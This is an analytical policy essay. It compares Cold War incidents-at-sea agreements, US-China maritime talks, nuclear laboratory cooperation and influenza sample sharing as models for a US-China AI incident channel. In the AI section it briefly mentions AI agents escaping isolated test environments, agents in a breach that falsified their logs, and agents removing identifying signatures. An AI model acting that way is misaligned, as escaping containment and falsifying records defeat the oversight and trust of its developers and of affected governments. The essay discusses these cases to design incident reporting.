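Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, describes how American and Soviet crews in the 1960s bumped each other's ships, aimed weapons at them and shone searchlights at their bridges. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes of the American carrier *Essex*, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew. Soviet warships also collided with the destroyer *Walker*, which was trying to stop them from disrupting flights from another carrier. A captain had no quick way to tell whether a bomber turning towards his ship was attacking or only showing off.

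The United States proposed talks in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to a summary of the agreement by FAS, the Federation of American Scientists. After that, the naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, puts their speed down to keeping the talks practical and out of the political limelight. The agreement has six main parts:

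- **Keeping clear.** Ships stay far enough apart to avoid any risk of collision and do not disrupt the other side's formations. A ship that is watching another must not endanger it.
- **No mock attacks.** Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or light up their bridges. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships.
- **Signals.** Ships in sight of each other use internationally recognised signals to show what they are doing, for instance when submarines are exercising below.
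- **Advance notice.** Each side normally gives three to five days' warning of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft.
- **Reporting.** The navies exchange information about incidents through their attachés in the two capitals.
- **Review.** Delegations meet every year to go over how the agreement has worked.

The first review led to a protocol in 1973 that also banned mock attacks on non-military ships.

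The agreement did not require either navy to give up a ship or a weapon, and it does not say how far apart ships must stay. According to Pedrozo, the Soviet side asked for a fixed distance in the first round of talks and the Americans refused. An American ship could therefore keep watching Soviet exercises from close by, as long as it did so safely. The captain decides what is safe. According to a paper published by JIIA, a Japanese foreign policy institute, the agreement relied on commanders' self-control. Russian dissatisfaction lasted, and in 2016 Vladimir Komoyedov, a former commander of the Black Sea Fleet, complained that the agreement set no approach distance, according to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute.

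### Did incidents become rarer?

Pedrozo writes that the number of incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. He takes the figures from another author and does not explain who counted or what they counted. The agreement probably led officers to record a larger share of incidents, because a manoeuvre that was merely rude before 1972 could be a violation afterwards. If so, the true fall was larger than the reported one. But relations between the two governments were also improving, which may explain some of the fall.

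The number of incidents also depends on how often the navies met. Suppose, with invented figures, that they met 1,000 times in the first year and 2,000 times in the last. A fall from 100 incidents to 40 would mean that the share of meetings that went wrong fell from 10% to 2%. If they met only 400 times in the last year, the share would have stayed at 10%.

One ship can also distort a year's total. In April 1980 the United States sent the landing ship *Harlan County* to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that the Americans claimed six violations in eight days, and two more incidents followed within the month. Together, the six claimed violations and two later incidents would be a fifth of a year's total at the lower rate.

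John Lehman, Navy secretary under Reagan, gave more useful evidence at a news conference in 1983. When a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, he said, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting "and those practices stopped." The Americans also changed how their aircraft joined up with Soviet bombers after the Soviet side objected. Lehman was praising his own service's work, but he served a president who distrusted most agreements with Moscow. His account is evidence that routine contact changed what both navies did. No one has shown as much for the messengers in Cuba. But the changes concerned everyday conduct, and they could take up to a year after a complaint.

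### The agreement under strain

The *Harlan County* incidents came four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and the next annual review was due in Moscow on 12 May 1980. The head of the US Navy, Admiral Thomas Hayward, considered postponing it. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued against this because the Soviet government might claim that the Americans had breached the agreement and demand to renegotiate it, and because the review was the proper place to complain about the *Harlan County* incidents. The delegation went to Moscow.

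After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States cut most of the socialising from the reviews. Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport in 1979, whereas their 1981 programme included the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in Virginia. The Soviet delegates were annoyed and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Winkler reports that the reviews were still cordial from 1981 to 1983, the years before Lehman's favourable verdict. The reviews evidently did not depend on the hospitality, although delegates who had known each other since the 1970s may still have drawn on old ties.

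There is less evidence from actual crises. During the October 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides. Pedrozo says that no serious incidents occurred between the two navies and partly credits the agreement. But the agreement was only 17 months old, and both governments had other strong reasons to avoid a naval battle. Many less serious incidents could also have occurred. Pedrozo gives no example of a captain who held back because of the rules, so the war shows that the agreement was compatible with restraint, but perhaps not that it caused any.

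On 12 February 1988 two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped the American warships *Yorktown* and *Caron* off Crimea. The American ships were testing a Soviet rule that foreign warships needed permission to pass through its territorial sea, the coastal waters a state controls. The 1972 agreement covers the high seas, so it arguably did not apply there. Rules about safe manoeuvring can also do little when a commander has decided to hit the other ship. The two governments settled the legal question in September 1989, when they jointly declared that warships could pass without notice or permission.

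The annual reviews continued after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* (2017) records one at Newport in July 2017. The pandemic prevented a review in 2020, and the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) announced another on 25 May 2021, nine months before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It is unclear whether the two navies have held a review since. Winkler wrote in May 2022 that the war could justify withdrawing from such agreements, but that the negotiators had a time like this in mind. Moscow has similar agreements with other NATO members, including Greece, Portugal and Turkey, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

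### Why the US–China version worked less well

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It set up regular consultations about safety at sea but did not set rules like those in the 1972 agreement.

The 1998 agreement between the United States and China faced its first serious test on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days until the US ambassador negotiated their release. According to Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Chinese officials did not answer a call on the hotline between the two capitals. The two militaries discussed the collision at a special meeting under the agreement in September, but the agreement played no recorded part in ending the crisis.

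In March 2009 two Chinese cargo ships tried to snag the cable that the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* was towing, then stopped in front of it, forcing it to make an emergency stop. FAS's *Incidents at Sea* (2009) called the 1998 agreement "evidently inadequate" for the dispute and expressed hope for one like the 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union. Pedrozo, who had worked in the Pentagon during the negotiations for the 1998 agreement, thought an agreement on the Soviet model would fail too.

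Pedrozo's best argument is that China's legal interests at sea differ from the Soviet Union's. The Soviet navy sailed worldwide, so Moscow wanted freedom of navigation almost as much as the United States did. China considers foreign surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, a hostile act, while the United States considers it legal. A government that wants surveillance to stop has little use for rules that make it safer, and Pedrozo expected China to use any negotiation to push American ships further out.

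The vessels were different too. After 2001 the Chinese navy encountered American ships less often, and its pilots' interceptions became safer. But ships from the ocean and fisheries agencies took over the harassment, followed later by cargo ships and trawlers acting on the government's behalf. A navy-to-navy agreement would not have bound any of them. Jones (2019), a serving US naval officer, proposed that the two governments, rather than their militaries, re-sign the 1998 agreement. Pedrozo had already argued that even this would not have prevented the cargo ships' behaviour. He also objected that an agreement would flatter a small navy by treating it as an equal, but this objection is weaker now that China's navy has grown a great deal.

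In 2014 the two militaries agreed rules for encounters, and 21 countries adopted a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea. Marine Link, a shipping news site, quoted a warning that breaking the agreed terms had no consequence. A dangerous encounter is most likely in the disputed waters of the East and South China Seas, but gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts* reported that a Chinese vice admiral, Xu Hongmeng, said the code would not affect conduct there.

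After Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several military dialogues, including the meetings under the 1998 agreement. They later resumed, and officers met twice in 2026. Before the American decision in 1980, Cifrino could warn that skipping a review might lose the navy its rules, whereas China could cancel a consultation without losing anything else. Cancelling also sent Washington a message. A meeting seems more likely to survive a quarrel if both sides need something that depends on it.

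### An AI version, clause by clause

In the IAPS publication *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body for AI modelled on the 1998 agreement. In another IAPS publication, Elmgren and Koh describe a voluntary channel for urgent warnings. These proposals include rough equivalents of much of the 1972 agreement.

| Question | At sea, under the 1972 agreement | For AI, as proposed |
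|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | A collision or a breach of listed rules | A sudden danger to life or property from an AI system |
| Who reports? | The navies, through attachés | Civilian agencies |
| Within what time? | No fixed deadline | Faster than existing hotlines, with no stated deadline |
| In what format? | Standard signals, then a report | A shared template |
| Who reviews? | Both navies, once a year | A standing dialogue after each incident |

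Both IAPS proposals leave out the rules of conduct. Elmgren and Koh want the channel to carry information and impose no enforceable commitments. That makes the channel easier to agree on, but if the 1972 agreement did reduce incidents, it was presumably because crews stopped doing dangerous things. An AI equivalent might forbid developers from running agents with hacking tools outside an isolated test system. The Chinese government could then complain about a breach at the next meeting even if nobody had meant harm.

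Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. An agent inside a Chinese hospital network might not qualify until a machine failed. They also exclude clearly adversarial incidents attributed to a state, and say the channel should not be used for attribution, which means establishing who was responsible. But in the hospital case, Beijing mainly wants to know whether the intrusion was an attack. A notice that one of the sender's agents had escaped from a test would answer that question, so the channel could hardly avoid attribution. The American proposal of September 2026 covered incidents serious enough to be national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Under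 that threshold, the sender would have to judge how serious an intrusion looks to the country that suffered it.

A warship's captain answers to an admiral, so the navy that signed the agreement can also carry it out. AI developers, however, are private firms that have to consider lawsuits and customers before they report anything to their government. The trawlers caused a similar difficulty, although they were working for their government. The 1973 protocol does not solve this problem, because it protects non-military ships from mock attacks but places no duties on them.

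Two captains at sea can see each other and exchange signals in minutes, so the attachés can take days over the paperwork. An AI agent has no crew to signal to and no visible position, and the Chinese side may not notice it for weeks. The warning between capitals therefore has to replace both the captains' signals and the attachés' report. The existing telephone link between the two defence ministries is too slow for this, because setting up a call takes 48 hours' notice. A short first message within hours, with the technical details to follow, would work better than a full report.

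Agents could in principle carry something like a flag, such as a digital signature that names the developer and gives a number to call. This would make an honest company's agent easier to identify, but an attacker would leave the signature off or forge one. An agent already behaving unexpectedly might also remove it; the agents in the Hugging Face breach falsified their logs.

The more reliably a government reports accidental intrusions, the more an unreported one looks like an attack. In the earlier invented example, 300 of 1,000 intrusions are accidents and 700 are attacks. Assume that attackers send no notice. If the other government reports only 15% of accidents, 255 accidents and all 700 attacks go unreported, so an intrusion without a notice has about a 27% chance of being an accident. If it reports 90% of accidents, only 30 go unreported, and the chance falls to about 4%. A company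 that has not yet noticed its agent's escape could therefore put its country under suspicion, unless both sides agree to draw no conclusions from silence in the first days.

A shared template for incident reports is probably the easiest part to copy. Elmgren and Koh suggest building on existing work, such as the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents. The content of the reports is harder to agree on. A report that a Soviet frigate had come too close revealed nothing secret to the Soviet navy, but a report that an agent had broken out of its test environment may reveal what an unreleased model can do and how its developer monitors it. It could also expose a weakness in the victim's network that others could exploit. Officials who fear giving this away will send vague reports, and the other side will learn little from them.

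The 1972 agreement's annual meeting let each navy raise a pattern of behaviour after tempers had cooled. AI review meetings would need to be more frequent, because a developer may replace a model before a yearly meeting takes place. A yearly meeting could still correct procedures that outlast any one model, such as how companies isolate their tests.

The two countries would also need to agree on which uses of AI agents are acceptable. Both governments spy on foreign computer networks, and neither is likely to report an agent that went too far while spying. In this respect, the AI case is more like the dispute over surveillance off the Chinese coast than the Cold War at sea, when the American and Soviet navies mostly agreed on where they were allowed to be.

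### The AI Risk and Incident Dialogue

In the dialogue that Godek and Elmgren propose, the two governments would develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, establish procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and consult after an incident and review it. Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, with subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists from the military and non-military sides. The governments would introduce the dialogue in phases. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as an autonomous drone that strays towards a ship.

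Godek and Elmgren argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue if it meets regularly, has a narrow scope and offers both sides something of value. The maritime meetings are mixed evidence for this. They have continued, with interruptions, since 1998, but China cancelled them during a crisis over Taiwan, and a crisis is when a warning about an AI agent would be hardest to believe. Elmgren and Koh would put their channel in civilian agencies because they think political shocks disrupt military institutions more. The proposed dialogue would put military and civilian subgroups under one coordinating group, so a dispute over the military subgroup could interrupt the civilian one.

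The scope is also wider than the principle suggests. Exchanging information about domestic AI governance could easily turn into an argument about chips, as the 2024 Geneva talks did. According to Stanciuc, the American side kept chip export controls out of the September 2026 talks. Excluding them protects the agenda as long as Chinese officials want the dialogue enough to accept the exclusion.

American critics may fear that China will demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. Elmgren and Koh reply that neither side can use the channel as leverage if both think they need it about equally. They see some signs of this in both countries' alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model, and in China's 2025 emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Their reply is plausible for accidents and for criminals with stolen models. It is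 weaker if one government expects to report most of the embarrassing incidents, and that could well be Washington, since American companies lead the field.

Another objection is that neither country has a mature domestic system for making companies report incidents, so officials would have little to share through the channel. Elmgren and Koh accept this but say that AI is advancing too quickly to wait and that a voluntary channel is cheap. They also want officials to use it regularly for non-emergency exchanges. The channel would cost little money, but if officials in Beijing came to expect warnings, an accident that an American company had not reported to its government would look worse to them than if the channel did not exist.

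## Working familiarity in nuclear safety and weapons laboratories

An incident channel gives an official in Beijing a number to call in Washington. The official may still not know whether the office that answers can read an AI agent's logs, how fast it can get facts out of a company, or which of its staff will admit to being unsure. People usually learn such things by doing a job with the other side. Working familiarity is the resulting knowledge of how the other side's people, equipment and offices function, and it can exist without trust.

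### Reactor safety after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not tell other countries for two days, until a Swedish power station detected the fallout and Sweden demanded an explanation. Five months later, member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If an accident could spread dangerous radioactive material across a border, the convention requires the state where it happens to immediately tell the countries at risk what happened, when and where.

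The convention is a promise between governments, which they can keep without any working familiarity and can also easily break. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia runs the Mayak nuclear plant, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there.

Engineers got to know one another's plants through a separate body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which companies that run reactors founded in Moscow in May 1989 and fund through fees. In a WANO peer review, experienced staff from other companies spend weeks at a plant, watch its operators at work and give the management a confidential list of weaknesses. Because the list is confidential, managers have less reason to hide problems. The companies also share an interest in one another's safety, which states seldom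 do, because an accident at one company's reactor turns the public against all of them. The reviews have continued for more than three decades, though nobody can know how many accidents they have prevented.

### From a first visit to a locked vault

The American and Russian weapons laboratories had more to hide. *Russian-American MPC&A* (Augustson and Phillips, 1996) describes how they came to work together. Augustson and Phillips wrote it while working on the programme at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb. MPC&A stands for material protection, control and accounting, which means guarding plutonium and enriched uranium, restricting who can handle them and knowing how much there is. The Soviet Union had relied on fences, armed guards and fear of the KGB. By the mid-1990s a Russian weapons scientist typically earned 30 to 50 dollars a month, and a worker who stole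 a small amount of uranium might have found a buyer.

The work went from first contact to installed equipment in about six years.

1. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Timeline* records. Soviet laboratory leaders invited Americans to their secret cities in 1990. According to Physics Today's *Doomed to Cooperate*, the Los Alamos director, Siegfried Hecker, won Washington's approval for exchanges only in December 1991.
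2. In February 1992 the laboratory directors visited each other. Scientists from Los Alamos and Arzamas-16, a closed city 250 miles east of Moscow, carried out a joint physics experiment in September 1993. Around this time they also talked informally about how to keep track of nuclear material.
3. In spring 1994 senators pressed Charles Curtis, the new under secretary of energy, to speed up work on Russian security. Curtis asked Hecker for ideas, and Hecker proposed extending the scientific work to nuclear material. Curtis found two million dollars.
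4. That June a small American team signed six contracts at Arzamas-16 in two days. Five were for components of a computerised system, and the sixth was for combining them into a working demonstration.
5. By January 1995 the demonstration was running. Workers entered by palm reader, badge and code. They scanned and weighed each container and checked its radiation against a stored record. If a container didn't reach the next room in time, an alarm sounded.
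6. In May 1995 Russia's atomic energy minister had the whole demonstration moved to a conference room beside his office, where well over a hundred officials and plant staff saw it in a single day.
7. Meanwhile, American and Russian teams were installing equipment around real material. At Obninsk, near Moscow, eight tons of plutonium and enriched uranium lay in disks the size of hockey pucks. The teams put radiation detectors at the gate and the doors and began labelling tens of thousands of disks, a task they expected to take three years.

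The Russians designed and built the demonstration, and about half of its 39 systems were Russian, so each side had to learn what the other's equipment could do and how its institutes worked. The two governments had signed their own agreement on nuclear material in 1993, but it produced very little until the laboratories got involved, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Materials*. The programme also spread inside Russia, where the navy visited an improved building at Moscow's Kurchatov Institute in February 1996 and then signed its own contracts.

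Over twenty years the United States spent roughly $4 billion on this work, which improved security at hundreds of locations and trained some 10,000 people. In the *Epilogue* to *Doomed to Cooperate*, a history by participants that he edited, Hecker (2023) writes that none of the West's fears about the Russian complex came true. No one stole or sold a weapon, and thieves took very little material. The programme probably deserves some of the credit. But in 1996, when most sites had no new equipment, Augustson and Phillips knew of no theft of enough material for a bomb, so the old Soviet controls, or luck, had worked until then.

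A smaller line of work dealt with warheads. The two governments signed an agreement on warhead safety and security in December 1994 and let it expire in June 2005. Nine Russian weapons experts trained at Los Alamos in 1994 on a mobile X-ray system for use in nuclear accidents, and an American team formally handed over the equipment in December 1995, according to *Russian/US nuclear weapons labs share NDT technologies for emergency response*. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' chronology, which continues to 2015, lists no accident in which anyone used the system.

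### The exchange with China

The Chinese exchange grew out of a friendship between the American physicist Ray Nix and the Chinese physicist Yang Fujia, who worked in the same research group in Copenhagen in 1964. They stayed in touch while their countries had no diplomatic relations, and in 1978 Yang came to Los Alamos with a Chinese delegation. Yang later arranged visits between Los Alamos and the Chinese weapons programme, according to Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Their friendship is good evidence for premise 3, that ties outlast a political break, though Yang was unusually well connected.

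Hecker also reports that in 1994 Yang advised him that he could deal directly with the Chinese weapons academy if he came as a scientist, but that an official had to go through the military commission in Beijing, with "no mixing". Hecker later learned that the academy's director could approve foreign visits himself unless foreign officials took part. This kind of practical familiarity, knowing which office can approve a request on its own, might save a day in an emergency.

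Formal cooperation with China began after a State Department letter of July 1994. Workshops started in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. Prindle, who managed the China projects at Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, explains in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998) that the programme was much smaller than the Russian one and that the United States sent no money to China. At a workshop in August 1997, American scientists explained how their laboratories help the government control nuclear exports. A Chinese representative said afterwards that his colleagues now had "a clear picture" of how the American government, laboratories and experts fit together. The two sides also drafted a glossary of terms for guarding nuclear material. In mid-1998 they held their largest joint event, a week-long demonstration of security equipment near Beijing.

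American concern about Chinese spying ended the exchange. In 1995 a man walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China held secret details of American warheads. In January 1999 a congressional committee under Christopher Cox finished a report concluding that China had stolen the designs, and in March the New York Times reported that the leak came from Los Alamos. Chinese contacts with the American weapons laboratories then stopped for several years, so the two countries had no laboratory programme to call on when their aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001.

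| Programme | Years | Money | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| WANO peer reviews | Since the early 1990s | Members' fees | Confidential reviews of power plants |
| US–Russian work on nuclear material | 1994–2014 | About $4 billion from the United States | New security systems at hundreds of locations; some 10,000 people trained |
| US–China laboratory exchange | 1994–1999 | Small; no American money went to China | Workshops, a draft glossary and one large demonstration |

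The personal ties survived the Cox report. In January 2004 Hecker met Hu Side, who had led the Chinese academy, and Hu said he wanted to resume cooperation. But General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's weapons research, first required a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who headed the American nuclear weapons agency, could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but never to "beneficial". Hu told Hecker that Qian would not give way because many Chinese people had also believed the Cox report, and some had come to despise the country's weapons pioneers as copyists. In 2014 a specialist told Nextgov that the Chinese side was still reluctant and had previously demanded an official apology (*U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions*).

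A narrower programme with China's civilian nuclear institute did resume. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, Chinese agencies and American laboratories improved the protection of radioactive material at 11 facilities near the venues. Hecker credits this partly to earlier work between Los Alamos and a former leader of the weapons academy.

### Slow emergencies and fast ones

The collapse of the Soviet Union is the best example of nuclear scientists using old ties in an emergency. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a master's thesis at American University, applies Peter Haas's idea of an epistemic community to US–Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s. It finds that contacts made before the Cold War ended were among the biggest reasons for the cooperative programmes' early success, and that scientists helped define what each country wanted from them. The dates support this. When the Soviet Union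 broke up in December 1991, the laboratories already had contacts and proposals to discuss. Their directors were exchanging visits within two months. But this emergency lasted for years, and both governments wanted help with it.

A much faster one came on 25 January 1995, when Russian radar operators mistook a research rocket launched from Norway for an American nuclear missile. President Boris Yeltsin came within eight minutes of ordering a counterattack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000), though some specialists doubt he came that close. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crew. The model vault at Arzamas-16 started running that same month, so American and Russian weapons scientists were probably closer than they had ever been. Their familiarity didn't help, because they worked on vaults and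 uranium and the people who needed reassurance were radar officers.

The two militaries tried to fill this gap at the end of 1999, when people feared that computers would fail as the date changed to 2000. For about two weeks, American and Russian officers watched together for false signs of a missile attack from a $4.5 million centre in Colorado. Each crew had three officers from each country and two American translators. The centre received American warning data and had a secure telephone line to Moscow. If either side's equipment showed a launch, the officers could compare it with what the other side saw and then tell Moscow.

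The design was sensible, but the centre never had to deal with a false alarm. Its crews detected three Scud missiles that Russia fired at Chechnya, though they flew too short a distance to fall within the centre's remit. Russia refused to supply its own electronic data, and some analysts suspected it was hiding how far its warning system had decayed. Talks on sharing data had already broken down in the spring, when NATO bombed Serbia. In June 2000 the two presidents agreed to set up a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened.

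Russia's seizure of Crimea in early 2014 directly tested premise 4, that officials can reach the right people and governments let them speak. Hecker writes in the epilogue that from February of that year both governments refused to authorise meetings between their nuclear weapons scientists or let them attend each other's conferences, just when private contact might have been most useful. He still describes a "reservoir" of good will that the two countries could draw on later, and cites their close work on the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme as an example of what remained possible. The agreement shows that the two governments could still cooperate on a nuclear problem, but Hecker offers no evidence that the laboratory ties helped.

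Specialists have been useful during the war at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian troops captured in March 2022. Ukrainian and Russian engineers had run reactors of the same Soviet design for decades and knew one another's equipment very well. This familiarity did not protect the plant, and it made it easier for Russia's state nuclear company to take over.

Russia and Ukraine could both deal with staff from the IAEA, which has kept a small team at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant since September 2022. All six reactors are shut down but still need outside electricity to cool their fuel. In September 2025 the plant lost its last power line and ran on diesel generators for about a month. The agency negotiated local ceasefires with both sides so crews could repair the lines, and power returned in October. Its staff had access, technical knowledge and a claim to neutrality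 that no Russian or Ukrainian engineer could make. They also had limits that matter for an AI incident. They have confirmed drone damage without saying who launched the drones, and Russia has sometimes kept them out of parts of the site.

### Good relations, money and spies

Rivals may simply cooperate when they are getting on well, and the programmes did begin in good times. Yuri Churikov, who took part at one of the Russian laboratories, said that cooperation and trust are possible "in the presence of normal state-to-state relations". Later cooperation followed the state of relations less closely. The bombing of Serbia in 1999 stopped the talks on missile warning, yet the two governments signed a new agreement on nuclear material that October. The warhead safety agreement lapsed in 2005, the same year Presidents Bush and Putin extended other nuclear security work. Russia also declared the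 joint work at its own facilities essentially complete in 2013, before it seized Crimea. The exchange with China failed to restart in 2004, even though Colin Powell, then secretary of state, had called relations the best in thirty years. Cooperation therefore sometimes lapsed while relations were good and sometimes continued through a moderate quarrel. No laboratory programme described here survived a rupture as deep as that of 2014. European scientists working with Russia outside the nuclear field faced a similar test in 2022.

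Money is a stronger objection in Russia's case. Augustson and Phillips planned to spend about a third of their budget on Russian salaries. A third of the first two million dollars would have paid more than 1,000 weapons scientists their usual 50 dollars a month for a year. Poverty cannot be the whole explanation, because the Soviet laboratories proposed cooperation in 1990, before the Soviet Union collapsed. But the American University thesis finds that the scientists' influence later weakened as the Russians lost resources and bureaucratic interests widened existing divisions among the specialists. The Chinese scientists got no American money and wanted scientific knowledge instead. Hu told Hecker that only about 100 of the academy's 20,000 staff worked on guarding nuclear material and related tasks, the subject Washington most wanted to discuss. A programme that depends on what one side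 can offer, whether money or knowledge, may end when the other side no longer needs it.

Fear of spying did the most damage, and it had some basis on both sides. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded in 1999 that China had obtained secret warhead information by espionage and probably used it to guide its own designs. The joint programme cannot have been the source of what the CIA received in 1995, because its first workshops came a year later. Earlier visits could have been the source, though nobody has proved it. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* defends the programme and says that elaborate controls were in place from the start. Hecker also remembers the controls, and complains that Los Alamos lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons scientists because of them.

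Americans were also collecting information. Three of the five Americans who toured China's nuclear test site in 1990 had links to American intelligence, and Hecker says the Chinese knew that only the other two were full weapons scientists. What the visitors learned about the tunnels later let the United States estimate the size of Chinese explosions more precisely, according to the American Foreign Service Association. In 1996 the institute that had run China's tests turned down a joint study of earth tremors from mining, because the data might have revealed the size of past tests.

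Visitors to the laboratories also learned less about a government's plans than they might have supposed. In October 1994 Hecker spent a week with the Chinese weapons academy and found his hosts candid and much like his own colleagues. They told him they hoped to carry out a few more nuclear tests. He did not learn until much later that the academy had exploded a device that same week, while its director was hosting him. Similarly, an American evaluator could learn a great deal about a Chinese institute from five years of joint AI tests without learning of an operation under way in the same building.

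McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, suggests that nuclear cooperation between great powers is more likely to last when leaders do not think it will change who is ahead, they plan for the long term, and cheating is hard to hide. His three cases date from 1955 to 1966 and include no laboratory programme, so they do not test the theory on the laboratories, but it fits them fairly well. Locking a vault in Obninsk made both Russia and the United States safer without giving Russia an advantage. The exchange with China ended once Congress believed that China was using American secrets to catch up with the United States, and Brooks could not get officials to write the word "beneficial" even when they wanted to start again.

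McDonnell also advises negotiators to make inspections intrusive enough to catch cheating but not so intrusive that they become intelligence gathering. This would be hard to do with AI models because a thorough joint test, like a detailed incident report, would show the other side what a model can do.

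## Permission to share in influenza surveillance and the first weeks of COVID-19

On 3 January 2020 Gao Fu, head of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC), told his American counterpart, Robert Redfield, about a pneumonia outbreak in Wuhan. The same day, China's National Health Commission, the country's top health authority, ordered laboratories not to publish anything about the disease without approval. Gao and Redfield could easily reach each other, but neither could lift the restrictions on Chinese scientists.

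Permission to share is the authority, from a government or an employer, to give information or material to outsiders. An evaluator in Beijing might have an American colleague's private number and still lose their job for reading that colleague a server log over the phone. Premise 4 requires both the number and the permission. A government can give standing permission for a whole class of material, or it can make people ask each time. Influenza laboratories mostly work under standing permission, but the Chinese laboratories that first found the COVID-19 virus had to ask before sharing.

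### How influenza laboratories share viruses

Influenza viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need fresh samples from all over the world. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, has coordinated a network of laboratories for this purpose since 1952. The network is now called the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System, and a virus passes through it in four steps.

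1. A clinic takes a swab from a patient and sends it to the national influenza centre, a laboratory that the health ministry chooses and WHO recognises.
2. The national centre tests the swab, reports the result to a public database and sends some of its viruses to a WHO collaborating centre. Atlanta and Beijing each host one, as do London, Melbourne and Tokyo.
3. The collaborating centre checks whether the virus differs, in its genes and in how antibodies respond to it, from the strains in current vaccines.
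4. WHO recommends strains for the northern hemisphere's vaccine every February and for the southern hemisphere's every September.

WHO's Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS) began with 26 laboratories. According to WHO's *70 years of GISRS* (2022), it had grown to 148 national centres in 124 countries and seven collaborating centres, and its laboratories sent the collaborating centres about 20,000 virus samples a year. *The Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System* (Zhang and Wood, 2018) credits it with 65 years of building trust. Wenqing Zhang runs WHO's influenza programme, so she is not a neutral judge. A simpler explanation for why countries share is that each one that sends viruses gets back a vaccine recommendation that takes its own strains into account.

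Countries have stopped sharing when they doubted they would benefit. Indonesia withheld samples of H5N1 bird flu in 2007 because it expected foreign companies to turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO's members responded in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which asks countries to share dangerous strains and promises them access to vaccines and other help in return. WHO reports that 15 of the 17 countries that found animal influenza in people in 2020 and 2021 shared the viruses, and that the other two had no material left.

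The system worked best between China and the United States in 2013. At the end of March, Chinese laboratories identified H7N9, a bird flu virus never before seen in people, in three patients. China notified WHO on 31 March and released the genomes through GISAID, a database for influenza sequences. The Beijing centre then sent live virus to other collaborating centres, including the one in Atlanta, which used it to prepare tests and candidate vaccines. The first patients had fallen ill in February, but once the laboratories had identified the virus, sharing took only days.

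That permission did not last, although the specialists, laboratories and written rules remained in place. In August 2018 the New York Times reported that the Chinese government had withheld H7N9 samples from the United States for more than a year, while a trade dispute between the two countries grew.

### December 2019 to January 2020

The virus that causes COVID-19 is a coronavirus, so the influenza rules did not cover it. Most of the dates below come from *COVID-19 and China*, a Congressional Research Service chronology for the US Congress, and *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020), an investigation by the Chinese news organisation Caixin.

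| Date | Inside China | Outside China |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December | A genomics company tells a Wuhan hospital that a patient has a new coronavirus. A doctor, Zhang Jixian, reports three members of one family with the same pneumonia. | |
| 30–31 December | Wuhan's health commission alerts hospitals, and its notices leak online. It then announces 27 cases. | WHO's headquarters learns of the outbreak from ProMED, an American disease-alert service. |
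| 1 January | Hubei province reportedly orders genomics companies to stop testing and destroy their samples. | WHO asks China to verify the outbreak. |
| 2–3 January | Two state laboratories finish sequencing the virus. The National Health Commission restricts publication and samples. | Gao tells Redfield about the outbreak. |
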